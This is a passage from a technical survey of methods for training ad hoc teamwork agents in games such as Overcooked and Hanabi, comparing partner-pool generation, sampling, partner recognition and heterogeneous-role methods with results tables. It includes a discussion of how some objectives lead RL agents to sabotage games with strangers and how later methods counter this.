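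Penalising compatibility can also exclude partners that the learner needs. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a version of the corner game in which a pool covering all four corners has a LIPO value of 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on cross-play. A pool that covers only two corners, with two partners for each, has a value of 40 − 40α. The incomplete pool scores higher for every α above 0, and it also scores higher under BRDiv.

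### Partners that fail on purpose

Neither objective distinguishes partners that fail with a stranger because they have a different plan from partners that fail deliberately. For example, three partners might all walk to the same corner, but each begin with its own private signal, such as a step to one side and back, and stand still for the rest of the game if the teammate doesn't return it. The matrix then has values near 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, and its BRDiv value approaches 15, the maximum for three partners. A learner that trained with this pool would practise returning three different signals, but would always go to the same corner.

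Sarkar and colleagues call such signals handshakes. In their Overcooked example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start, and a teammate from the same training run picks it up. If the plate stays where it is, the partner is a stranger, and the cook stops cooperating. The signal takes a few moments, so it barely reduces the self-play score.

Charakorn and colleagues acknowledged that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act against teammates who behave differently, and that such agents might be unsuitable for playing with people. They expected a learner trained with these agents to become more accommodating, because it would have to adopt whatever behaviour each partner required.

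In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) measured how common sabotage is. Their agents had to meet at one of four points, and leaving the playing area immediately ended the game. On average, agents from a pool of eight trained with LIPO ended 59% of their cross-play games this way. They could have made themselves incompatible by choosing different meeting points, but leaving the area was easier to learn.

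### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) started with one fixed agent, which they call the repulser, and trained a second to play well but follow conventions incompatible with the repulser's. Their baseline, a simpler version of LIPO, played a quarter of its training games with the repulser and received the negative of the usual reward in those games. It learned to recognise its own copies and to lose on purpose with anyone else.

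Their remedy, Adversity, relies on the fact that Hanabi players cannot see their own cards. Many different hands are consistent with what a player has observed. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The new agent plays a game with itself and chooses an action from what it has observed so far.
2. The program sets the real hidden cards aside and draws a plausible hand from a belief model, a network that predicts a player's hidden cards from the history of the game.
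3. With probability λ, the program uses a belief model that assumes the repulser made all the earlier moves. The repulser also makes the next move, and the reward changes sign.
4. Otherwise, the program uses a belief model from an earlier stage of the new agent's training. A copy of the new agent makes the next move, and the reward keeps its sign.
5. The new agent learns from this imagined outcome, and then the real game continues.

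The program picks the partner only after the agent has acted, so the agent cannot tell from its observations when to sabotage. To do well with both partners, it needs actions that its own copy will interpret correctly and the repulser will misinterpret. Cui and colleagues train the agent in seven stages. The first stage treats earlier moves as random, which stops hints from acquiring arbitrary meanings, and they lower λ from 0.25 to 0 over the later stages.

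They trained three new agents against each of four repulsers. In the table, sabotage means playing a card that the revealed information already shows to be unplayable. The last two columns give the scores for pairs of new agents from separate runs with the same repulser.

| Repulser | Sabotages per game, baseline | Sabotages per game, Adversity | Score with repulser, baseline | Score with repulser, Adversity | Score between runs, baseline | Score between runs, Adversity |
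|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that favours rank hints | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.64 | 24.09 |
| Agent that favours colour hints | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.36 | 10.93 |
| Imitator of human players | 2.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7.48 | 6.22 | 21.38 |
| Agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions | 2.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 9.07 | 3.39 | 8.33 |

All the new agents scored about 24 out of 25 in self-play. The baseline also sabotaged games with agents it had never trained against, at a rate of 1.57 per game, while Adversity's rate of 0.05 to 0.10 is close to the ordinary rate of mistakes and risky bets in Hanabi. Because of this sabotage, the baseline's almost exactly zero cross-play scores with the repulsers don't make it more successful than Adversity.

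Adversity also produced strategies that a person can describe. When the repulser favoured rank hints, the new agents consistently learned to use colour hints to mark playable cards. The method was less reliable with the last repulser in the table. The three agents trained to be incompatible with it scored 1.67, 5.53 and 20.00 when paired with it, so one of them was still largely compatible.

### CoMeDi and mixed-play

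Adversity's way of discouraging sabotage relies on hidden information, which the original Overcooked lacks. CoMeDi, from Sarkar and colleagues, instead penalizes sabotage by starting some self-play games from the middle of a game between agents from different teams.

CoMeDi trains partners one at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. The case for minimising cross-play comes from asking how much a new partner πₙ improves a pool. Let p(πₙ) be the probability that a future teammate plays like πₙ. If the pool supplies the best available match for each future teammate, adding πₙ raises the expected score by at least

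p(πₙ) · [ J(πₙ, πₙ) − max over earlier π of J(πₙ, π) ].

The bracketed term is large when πₙ plays well with itself and badly with every earlier partner. A saboteur also makes this term large, but few real teammates behave like one, so p(πₙ) is close to zero and adding it to the pool has almost no benefit.

CoMeDi minimises this loss for each new partner:

L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + α · J(πₙ, π*) − β · J_M(πₙ, π*)

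Here π* is the earlier partner that scores best with πₙ, and J_M is the return from mixed-play. A mixed-play game has two phases. In the first, which ends at a randomly chosen moment, the program picks either πₙ or π* to supply each player's action at each step, and it discards this part of the game. In the second, πₙ controls both players and trains with the normal reward.

The cook can no longer tell from an odd plate left on a counter whether it is in a game with a stranger, where it is rewarded for a low score, or in the second phase of mixed-play, where it is rewarded for a high score. If β is large enough, the cook does best by cooperating in either case.

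Sarkar and colleagues tested the weight β in a small game, Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions, and each must move one or two positions per turn. They gain a point for landing together, lose a little for landing apart, and lose a lot if either steps off the line. The game lasts two turns, so a perfect score is 2. The first partner, trained by ordinary self-play, tended to break ties by moving right, so a useful second partner would suit a teammate who breaks ties by moving left.

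| β | Self-play score | Score with first partner | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | Score with left-moving teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second partner sometimes stepped off the line to ruin a game with the first. At β = 0.5, the second partner played perfectly with itself and suited the left-moving teammate best. At β = 1, it moved back towards the first partner's convention.

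Another game shows how cross-play can find an incompatible plan that measures based on trajectories or action probabilities may miss. Two players choose left or right several times without seeing each other's moves. Many compatible plans lead to one reward, and a single plan leads to another. CoMeDi's second partner consistently found the single plan, because every other good plan also worked with the first partner. With a method that rewarded different action probabilities, both partners almost always learned plans that led to the first reward. Sarkar and colleagues expect the same of TrajeDi's learner, because only one trajectory leads to the second reward.

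### CoMeDi with human players

Sarkar and colleagues then recruited 25 people online to play 40-second rounds of Overcooked with four agents. One agent was trained through self-play. Each of the other three learned from a pool of eight partners by imitating them and practising with itself. The table gives the average scores in two kitchens: Coordination Ring, a narrow loop where players easily block each other, and the simpler Cramped Room.

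| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| Pool with different action probabilities | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Incompatible pool without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

CoMeDi's lead over every other agent was statistically significant in both kitchens. Eight other people played in person with a human expert and averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring. CoMeDi scored higher (p = 0.045), but the two groups compared were small and played under different conditions.

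The players' behaviour suggests that the agent did not succeed only because it had learned more conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people most often followed the pool's first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. No player kept to one convention throughout, so the successful agent probably benefited as much from handling departures from a convention as from having learned several.

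Results with simulated partners were less consistent. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, CoMeDi scored 2.94 with an agent trained on human data, while the self-play agent scored 4.52 with the same partner. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that the self-play agent's habits happened to match the partner's. They also note that mixed-play fails if players can signal to each other without lowering their score. With a chat channel, for example, players could repeat a handshake after every step and always know who they were playing with.

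### Generating partners with a learned model

Loo and colleagues looked for a way to prevent sabotage using fewer real games. They first trained one agent together with a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to the players' actions. Later agents learned mostly from games that this model simulated. Some simulated self-play games started from positions that arose in play between strangers, which serves the same purpose as mixed-play without requiring more real games.

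The test of the sabotage remedy in the meeting game used the exact rules of movement instead of a learned model. Agents left the playing area in 1.1% of cross-play games, compared with 9% for CoMeDi and 59% for LIPO. CoMeDi's exits came mainly from the last two of its eight agents, and the eighth left in 57% of its games. Mixed-play may therefore become less effective as the pool grows, although a single run with eight agents is weak evidence.

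With a learned model, the method produced strongly incompatible pools in five Overcooked kitchens. Its agents averaged 12.36 dishes in self-play and 0.42 in cross-play. The figures were 8.95 and 1.32 for LIPO, and 9.35 and 2.80 for CoMeDi. Loo and colleagues then trained a learner with each pool and tested it with new partners generated by all three methods:

| Source of the test partners | Learner trained with LIPO pool | Learner trained with CoMeDi pool | Learner trained with world-model pool |
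|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
| CoMeDi | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| World model | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |
| Average | 5.66 | 5.11 | 5.80 |

The learners' average scores differed little, despite the large differences between the pools. LIPO's saboteurs did not visibly harm the learner that trained with them. When paired with CoMeDi's better-behaved partners, it scored at least as well as the other learners. This fits Charakorn and colleagues' expectation but not the study with people, where mixed-play brought a clear gain. The two experiments trained their learners differently, so how much sabotage harms a learner may depend on how it uses the pool.

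### Choosing partners by the learner's regret

LIPO and BRDiv generate a pool without checking what the learner can already do. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) criticises this separation and uses incompatibility inside the learner's own training loop. Regret offers another way to connect the two steps. The learner's regret with partner μ is the score it misses by not playing the best response:

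Regret(π, μ) = J(BR(μ), μ) − J(π, μ)

If the learner can already follow a partner to three of the four corners, its regret with those partners is 0. A partner that heads for the remaining corner, which is worth 0.75, produces a regret of up to 0.75, so a search for high-regret partners finds the missing convention.

*ROTATE* (2025) builds its training on this measure. According to *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, the method alternates between generating competent partners with which the current learner has high regret and training the learner with all the partners generated so far. It can still generate saboteurs, because a partner that cooperates only after a handshake produces high regret in any learner that doesn't know the handshake. Loo and colleagues report that *ROTATE* uses games that begin in self-play and switch to cross-play partway through.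 The learner can then take over after an opening handshake has succeeded.

*JaxAHT* compared *ROTATE*, BRDiv, CoMeDi, TrajeDi and several other methods under equal computing budgets in Level-Based Foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. None was consistently best. The benchmark also found that training a new agent from scratch with a single partner often underestimates the best possible score with that partner. Methods that estimate best responses during training can therefore underestimate a partner's competence or a learner's regret.

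### Cost and access

A pool of K partners has K² − K pairings between one partner and another's best response. Doubling the pool roughly quadruples this number, from 56 pairings for 8 partners to 240 for 16. TrajeDi can reuse each recorded game to compare all the partners, but measuring cross-play requires new games for each pairing. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) trains BRDiv pools of 10 partners and estimates cross-play scores from 20 games of up to 400 steps. At 20 games per pairing, one pass over all 90 pairings would take up to 720,000 steps.

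CoMeDi plays its cross-play training games only with the most compatible earlier partner, but it must first test all the earlier partners to identify it. For the eighth agent in a pool, Loo and colleagues count eight batches of games per training update with LIPO, nine with CoMeDi and one with their world model. The world model increases the computation needed to train the first agent. *JaxAHT* used faster software to cut a BRDiv training run of three million steps from 44 minutes to under 2, though the number of pairings still grows at the same rate.

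The methods differ in what they must have available during training:

| Method | Order of training | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| LIPO | All partners together | Games between all pairs of partners |
| BRDiv | All partners and best responses together | Games between every partner and every best response |
| Adversity | One new agent against a fixed agent | The fixed agent, a belief model of it, and a simulator that can continue from imagined hands |
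| CoMeDi | One partner after another | Games with every earlier partner, including games in which it takes over either seat partway through |
| World-model method | One partner after another | Every earlier partner, stored games and a learned model of the game |
| *ROTATE* | Partners and learner in turn | The current learner and the accumulated partners |

Adversity also requires a game in which players take turns and see each other's actions. LIPO and BRDiv compare only scores, so unlike TrajeDi, they allow partners with different sets of actions in the same pool. All six methods assume that the task stays the same, because a low cross-play score indicates incompatible conventions only if both partners learned the same game.

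CoMeDi comes closest to sequential arrival, since it adds partners one by one without retraining the old ones. However, each new partner must still play with every earlier one during training. If the first partner in the corner game were no longer available, the third could head for the first one's corner without penalty, and the pool would contain the same convention twice.

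## Training one agent against the whole pool

Lupu and colleagues trained the learner while its partners were still changing. Most later methods finish the partners first and freeze them, so the learner has to adapt to them and they never adapt to it. The learner maximises

Σₖ p(k) · J(π, μₖ),

where p(k) is the share of training games played with partner μₖ. Designers still have to decide how often each partner should play, and how the learner can tell which partner it is facing.

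### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a simple method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy of each before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. The learner then trained with these 96 frozen partners, each equally likely to appear. The earlier copies add less skilled partners and require no extra self-play.

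To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues removed the early versions, varied the size and memory of the partners' networks, or did both. The table gives average deliveries per game with unseen partners, across five kitchens:

| Unseen partners | FCP | No early versions | Varied networks | Varied networks, no early versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
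| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Training without the early versions cut the number of soups the learner delivered with the imitator by more than half. Varying the partners' networks recovered part of that drop but didn't help when the early versions were included. In these kitchens, practice with unskilled partners seems to have mattered more than practice with a wider range of expert ones.

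Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents from several training methods. Teams with FCP agents delivered the most soup on average, and people preferred these agents to all the others, including one trained with an imitator of human players. The imitator learned from half of a dataset with only five recorded games per kitchen, so an agent trained with a better imitator might have matched the FCP agents. In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agents also behaved more like people, using both pots almost equally while the other agents strongly preferred one.

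### Maximum Entropy Population-based training

FCP leaves the variety of conventions to chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, instead reward each partner for choosing actions that are rare in the pool. In their method, MEP, each of the n partners trains by self-play with the reward

r(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s), where π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s).

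Here π̄ is the average policy of the pool, and α sets the size of the bonus. If four of five partners always pick up an onion in some situation and the fifth always picks up a plate, picking up the onion earns a bonus of 0.22α and picking up the plate earns 1.61α. The expected bonus is the entropy of the average policy, which gives the method its name. For a pool of n partners, computing it takes n policy evaluations per game state, whereas the number of comparisons between pairs of partners would grow with n².

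Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) note in *POPGEN* that this entropy is the sum of the individual partners' average randomness and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action choices. The bonus can therefore be as high for partners that act randomly as for partners with different habits. With two actions, for example, the entropy is 0.693 whether two partners always make opposite choices or both choose at random with equal probability. Only the game's own reward favours the first pool, and only where choosing at random lowers the score.

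### Uniform and prioritised sampling

Once the partners are ready, MEP gives harder ones more of the training games. Zhao and colleagues argue that a learner that meets all partners equally often can raise its average by exploiting the easy ones and neglecting the rest. They rank the partners from 1, for the one with which the learner currently scores highest, to n, for the one with which it scores lowest, and set

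p(k) = rank(k)^β / Σⱼ rank(j)^β.

With β = 0, all partners are equally likely. As β grows, the learner plays more often with its worst partner, so training comes closer to maximising the lowest score in the pool.

Suppose that a learner can adopt one of two styles of play with three partners. In this invented example, the last two columns give the average score under each sampling rule:

| | Easy partner | Medium partner | Hard partner | Uniform (β = 0) | Prioritised (β = 1) |
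|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 100 | 60 | 10 | 56.7 | 41.7 |
| Style B | 70 | 60 | 35 | 55.0 | 49.2 |

Uniform sampling favours style A. With β = 1, the easy, medium and hard partners appear in one sixth, one third and one half of the games, which favours style B. Switching from A to B loses the learner 30 points with the easy partner and gains it 25 with the hard one, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a low score with some future teammate matters more than a high average.

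Now suppose the hard partner picks up the only plate and never lets go. The team scores 0 whatever the learner does, so the learner can't tell from these games which actions are better. Uniform sampling wastes a third of the training on this partner. Prioritised sampling wastes half at β = 1 and three quarters at β = 3, because a partner that nobody can help always ranks last. Using ranks does limit this waste. Zhao and colleagues also considered making p(k) proportional to 1 divided by the score, which would give almost every game to a partner with a score close to 0.

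*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports this problem in a kitchen where one player must pass ingredients to the other across a counter. Games with ineffective partners produced little reward, so prioritised sampling selected those partners more often. Ranking partners by regret would avoid this, since a partner that no agent can help has a regret of 0, but it would require an estimate of the best possible score with every partner.

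Zhao and colleagues compared a learner trained with five MEP partners to a TrajeDi learner and an FCP learner trained with ten. The MEP learner scored highest with an imitator of human players in all five kitchens. Removing either the entropy bonus or prioritised sampling lowered its scores. It also had the highest average score with real people, about equal to that of two people playing together. Strouse and colleagues had used 32 seeds for FCP, so this comparison shows that MEP makes better use of a small pool, not that it beats FCP at full size.

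### Why the learner needs memory

A learner can respond differently to two partners only if it has observed something that distinguishes them. Suppose the three-action game lasts ten rounds and players see each other's moves after every round. One partner always plays action 1 and the other always plays action 2. A learner with no record of earlier rounds faces the same choice each time, so it does best with action 3 throughout and scores 10. A learner with memory can play action 3 once, see what its partner does, and match it in the other nine rounds, which scores 19.

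FCP's learner has a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. This memory makes adaptation possible, but training may still settle on a fixed style of play. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob then either guesses the number, earning 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0. Both then see the answer.

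A blind guess loses half a point on average, so always passing is safe. If Alice uses a different signal for each number, a Bob with a good memory could pass the first time he sees each of three signals, work out the fourth by elimination and still score at least 13 points. But to learn this, he needs to both remember the signals and act on what he remembers, and neither skill raises his score without the other. Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with pools of different sizes. With larger pools, he settled on a static policy and did worse than a method that explicitly identified Alice's convention.

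*PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, used a separate classifier to label a partner's skill as low, medium or high. It trained the learner with random mixtures of policies from the same skill level, so a small pool could supply a new partner in every round of training. In a kitchen with two pots, the resulting agent delivered 12.25 dishes per game, compared with 6.75 for an MEP agent that mostly ignored one pot. The classifier relies on earlier games with the same partner, so it has no evidence during the first game.

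### Choosing a specialist during the game

Ni and colleagues' method, TBS, identifies the partner within a single game. "Theory of mind" refers here to networks that predict what a partner will do next. The method replaces the single learner with several specialists:

1. Ten teams train with randomly chosen extra rewards, such as a bonus for picking up plates, to give them different habits.
2. The program swaps members between every two teams and divides the total score of the two mixed teams by the total score of the two original ones. If the original teams score 100 and 80 and the mixed teams 50 and 40, their similarity is 90/180, or 0.5.
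3. A clustering algorithm groups similar teams and chooses the number of groups. In one large kitchen, it found three.
4. One specialist trains with each group, meeting all its partners equally often.
5. For each group, a recurrent network learns to predict the next thing a partner will do with an object, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. Another network learns the same task from all groups together.
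6. In a new game, the agent starts with a random specialist. At every step, it compares each group's predictions so far with those of the general network and switches to the specialist whose group agrees best.

They tested the method in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten unseen partners. It did at least as well as a single best response in six kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. The agent did worse when it reconsidered its choice of specialist less often or when it judged the partner only by the most recent steps. When they increased the pool from 5 partners to 75 in the hardest kitchen, both methods improved, but the specialists improved more.

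Another method in the comparison also used specialists but chose among them with Bayesian probabilities. It matched the actions of the partner's original teammate more often than TBS did, yet its average score was lower, so the score depends on more than copying the original teammate's moves. Ni and colleagues trained the unseen partners with random extra rewards too, so the test only measures how well the agent recognises new examples of a familiar kind of partner. They did not test the agent with people.

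### Generating partners from a learned model

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, which uses a finite pool to generate an unlimited number of partners. It trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct data, on games between members of the pool. The first network compresses a stretch of play into a short list of numbers, z. The second predicts the player's next few actions from z and the current observation, so it can play as a new partner when given a new value of z. TALENTS groups the values of z into clusters. In each training game, it draws a partner from one cluster and gives the learner that cluster's label.

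In a real game, nobody supplies this label. The agent therefore gives each of the K clusters a weight and updates it whenever the partner acts:

w̃(c) ∝ w(c) · p(a | c)^η, and then w(c) = (1 − α) w̃(c) + α/K.

Here p(a | c) is the probability of the partner's actual move under cluster c, η is the learning rate, and α (unrelated to the α in MEP) is a small share that the formula spreads equally over all clusters. The agent responds to the cluster with the largest weight.

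The equal share matters when a partner changes strategy. For example, with two clusters and η = 1, suppose a partner makes 50 moves that are each four times as likely under cluster 1 as under cluster 2, then switches strategy so that the odds reverse. An agent with α = 0 needs more than 50 further moves to rate cluster 2 as more likely, while an agent with α = 0.1 needs two. In the experiments, a version with α = 0 also failed to adjust when a different partner took over halfway through a game, and it scored less in the second half.

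The table gives average scores with 12 unseen partners for learners based on an MEP pool. GAMMA is an earlier method that also generates partners from a learned model but doesn't group or label them for the learner.

| Method | Open kitchen | Hallway | Passing over a counter | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best response | 437 | 440 | 50 | 336 |
| GAMMA | 682 | 575 | 32 | 369 |
| TALENTS | 721 | 641 | 37 | 568 |

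TALENTS did best in every kitchen except the one where players pass ingredients over a counter, though its lead over GAMMA in the open kitchen is within the margin of error. In the ring kitchen, the single best response's score rose from 336 to 640 when its pool contained the same type of partner as the test, which nearly matched TALENTS at 648. A well-matched pool can therefore make explicit inference much less important. In a study with 119 people, teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative. The generator can do little more than blend behaviour it has seen, so a partner unlike any in the original pool remains a problem.

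### Partners written as code

PopGen, by Teiletche and colleagues, needs no original pool. A language model first writes many descriptions of players, such as a cook who specialises in filling pots, and keeps the best ones. It then turns each of these into a Python program. A second model reviews trial games to assess how often the program follows its description, and a third suggests corrections until the program is good enough or the attempts run out. The learner trains with the finished programs, using MEP's prioritised sampling.

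They tested learners with four hand-written partners in each of four games. The pools held four partners each, except that FCP's held twelve. The last column gives the average score with whichever partner suited the learner least in Overcooked:

| Source of the pool | Meeting at a landmark | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked | Overcooked, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
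| FCP | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 40.5 | 0.0 |
| MEP | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 33.8 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86.3 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 120.9 | 31.2 |

PopGen had the highest average in every game, though its Overcooked results varied widely between runs. The CoMeDi learner scored 141 and 112 with the two hand-written Overcooked partners that serve soup but never fetch onions, while the PopGen learner scored 53 with each. PopGen leads the Overcooked average mainly because its learner scored 341 with a partner that fills and starts the pot but never serves.

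The Overcooked comparison with self-play and FCP is weaker evidence for PopGen than it appears in the table. None of the 20 self-play partners that Teiletche and colleagues examined served a measurable amount of soup. They mostly put onions into pots, so learners trained with them had little reason to fetch onions themselves. By contrast, Strouse and colleagues' FCP agents delivered about ten soups per game with unseen partners. PopGen's advantage here is therefore partly due to poorly trained competitors, although being able to produce competent partners without reinforcement learning is still useful.

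Another experiment varied the number of different behaviours in PopGen's Overcooked pool while keeping the amount of training fixed. With one or two behaviours, every learner failed almost completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose sharply, to as much as 39, and the average levelled off after four. Loo and colleagues had found a looser connection between a pool's diversity and the learner's scores. PopGen also worked better when the language model wrote the partners' programs directly than when it wrote reward functions to train the partners. The programmed partners behaved as described in 66% of trial games, compared with 43% for the trained partners. PopGen, too, has not yet been tested with human players.

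### The cost of a larger pool

If every partner has its own network and store of recorded games, memory use grows in proportion to the size of the pool. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, made larger pools practical with a method called ScaPT. All the partners share one recurrent network, and each has a small output head, a few final layers that turn the shared network's output into that partner's actions. When one head selects an action, a penalty lowers the probability that the other heads assign to it. Without this penalty, all the partners soon acted alike.

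On a server with 128 gigabytes of main memory and 48 of graphics memory, TrajeDi and MEP had room for only one partner in five-player Hanabi. ScaPT had room for eight. With 40 unseen agents trained by ordinary self-play methods, its learner scored 11.39, against 4.22 for TrajeDi and 6.69 for MEP. Hui and colleagues then gave all three methods the shared network:

| Partners in the pool | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
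|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

With eight partners, MEP scored within a point of ScaPT, so most of ScaPT's original advantage came from fitting more partners into memory. All three methods did worse with 15 partners than with eight. Hui and colleagues do not determine why, but the shared layers may have been too small for so many partners, or each partner may have received too little training.

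Methods that recognise partners require additional computation. For each kitchen, Ni and colleagues needed about 2 GPU-hours to train the pool, 1 to 2 hours for each specialist and 1 to 3 GPU-hours for the prediction networks. TALENTS took 4 to 6 hours to train its partner generator and about 24 hours to train the learner. PopGen's partners take the least computation to run because they are short programs, but writing and correcting them requires repeated calls to language models.

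### Every update draws on the whole pool

Unlike TrajeDi's diversity term, the learner's training needs only the partners' moves, so in principle a person or a closed program could be a partner. In practice, training takes too many games for a person. Ni and colleagues trained each specialist for 40 million steps, or 100,000 full games. At one minute per game, a human partner would have to play for about 69 days without a break.

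All the partners also have to stay available throughout training. FCP may draw any of its 96 partners for the next game. MEP needs a recent score with every partner to keep its ranking current. TBS measures the similarity of all the teams before it groups them, and one new team can change the grouping. Frozen networks and programs are easy to store, but it may not be possible to store other people's agents. The TALENTS generator could imitate partners that have left, but it also learns from the whole pool at once.

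If the easy partner in the earlier example left halfway through training, nothing in the remaining objective would keep the learner from forgetting how to play with it.

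## Partners with different abilities or goals

Self-play with a single policy works only if that policy can fill either role, but in many teams the members cannot swap roles. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* gives the example of a robot arm that lifts objects too heavy for people, working beside a person who can move more flexibly. A policy trained to control the arm cannot also practise as the person. Partners are heterogeneous if their abilities, actions or goals differ from the learner's.

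The same paper includes a grid game that shows what a shared policy can lose. On each turn, both players choose a cell. Player 1 adds 1 to that cell and to its left and right neighbours, while player 2 adds 1 to the cell and to those directly above and below it. The reward is the total increase. Take an invented L-shaped grid, in which a row of three cells and a column of three share a corner:

| Chosen cell | Increase by player 1 | Increase by player 2 |
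|---|---|---|
| Middle of the row | 3 | 1 |
| Middle of the column | 1 | 3 |

With a separate policy for each role, the team can earn 6 per turn. A single policy that sees only the grid must choose with the same probabilities in both roles. If it picks the middle of the row with probability p and otherwise the middle of the column, player 1 averages 1 + 2p and player 2 averages 3 − 2p, so the team averages 4 per turn for any p. Adding the player's identity to the network's input would remove this limit, but one network would still have to learn both roles.

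### How MAZE trains two pools

The paper's method, MAZE, trains a pool of five learners and a pool of five partners at the same time. The learners always play one role and the partners the other. Each generation of training has five steps:

1. The program pairs each learner with a randomly chosen partner.
2. The pairs play, and both policies in each pair learn from the games. Each policy maximises the reward plus a bonus for choosing different actions from the others in its own pool, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each game state.
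3. The program tests the updated partners, and those in an archive of up to 20 earlier ones, with all five learners. This gives each partner a vector of five average returns.
4. An updated partner enters the archive if its vector is far enough from that of the most similar archived partner. Otherwise, the program keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the oldest partner leaves.
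5. A clustering algorithm sorts the archive into five groups with similar vectors, and the program draws one good partner from each group for the next generation.

After training, the five learners vote on every action. Learners and partners can have different sets of actions because the bonus compares policies only within a pool.

Suppose there were only two learners, and partners A, B and C had the return vectors (100, 20), (90, 25) and (20, 100). A is about 11 away from B and about 113 away from C. MAZE would therefore treat A and B as similar, even if they took different routes through the kitchen. LIPO and BRDiv do much the same by comparing scores. A less skilled version of A with returns of (50, 10) would be about 51 away from A, so the archive can also preserve differences in skill.

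### Results in four kitchens

The main experiments used four Overcooked kitchens. In a modified Cramped Room, one player can fetch onions and fill pots but cannot handle dishes or soup. In Asymmetric Advantages, the players work in separate rooms, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the dishes and the serving area. A variant of this kitchen makes some walks longer. In Forced Coordination, one player must pass ingredients and dishes across a counter to the other, who cooks and serves.

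The researchers first tested a basic version with one policy per role, fixed pairs, no diversity bonus and no archive. It scored higher than self-play in all four kitchens and in two versions of the grid game. It had no clear advantage in the ordinary Cramped Room, where both players can do everything, which supports the idea that different roles caused the higher scores elsewhere.

They then compared the full method with others, using four types of unseen partner. These are the average rewards with an imitator of human players:

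| Training method | Modified Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Longer walks | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 61.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 21.3 |
| TrajeDi | 81.0 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 25.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 101.2 | 38.4 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| MEP (entropy bonus) | 90.2 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 28.6 |
| MAZE | 118.6 | 112.0 | 111.5 | 25.0 |

MAZE's lead over every other method was statistically significant only in the kitchen with longer walks. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 142.6 with partners trained by self-play, the lowest of any method in the comparison. It did best in all four kitchens with partners from a separate run, but that run also used MAZE's training method.

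The other methods also had little training, with 7 million steps per agent and pools built from five policies. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, later trained Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajeDi learners for 100 million steps with pools of 36. In Asymmetric Advantages, these learners scored between 194 and 292 with the imitator, depending on the method and the role, compared with 112 for MAZE. MAZE therefore made better use of limited training, but its results don't show that the other methods cannot handle unequal roles. MAZE's developers had doubled the width of the self-play networks and trained them for almost three times as long, with little improvement, but differences in the training setup may matter more than network size.

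Eight people also played Asymmetric Advantages with agents trained using MAZE, MEP and Fictitious Co-Play. The average reward was highest with the MAZE agents, but this is weak evidence because the test had so few players and only one kitchen.

### Where the improvement comes from

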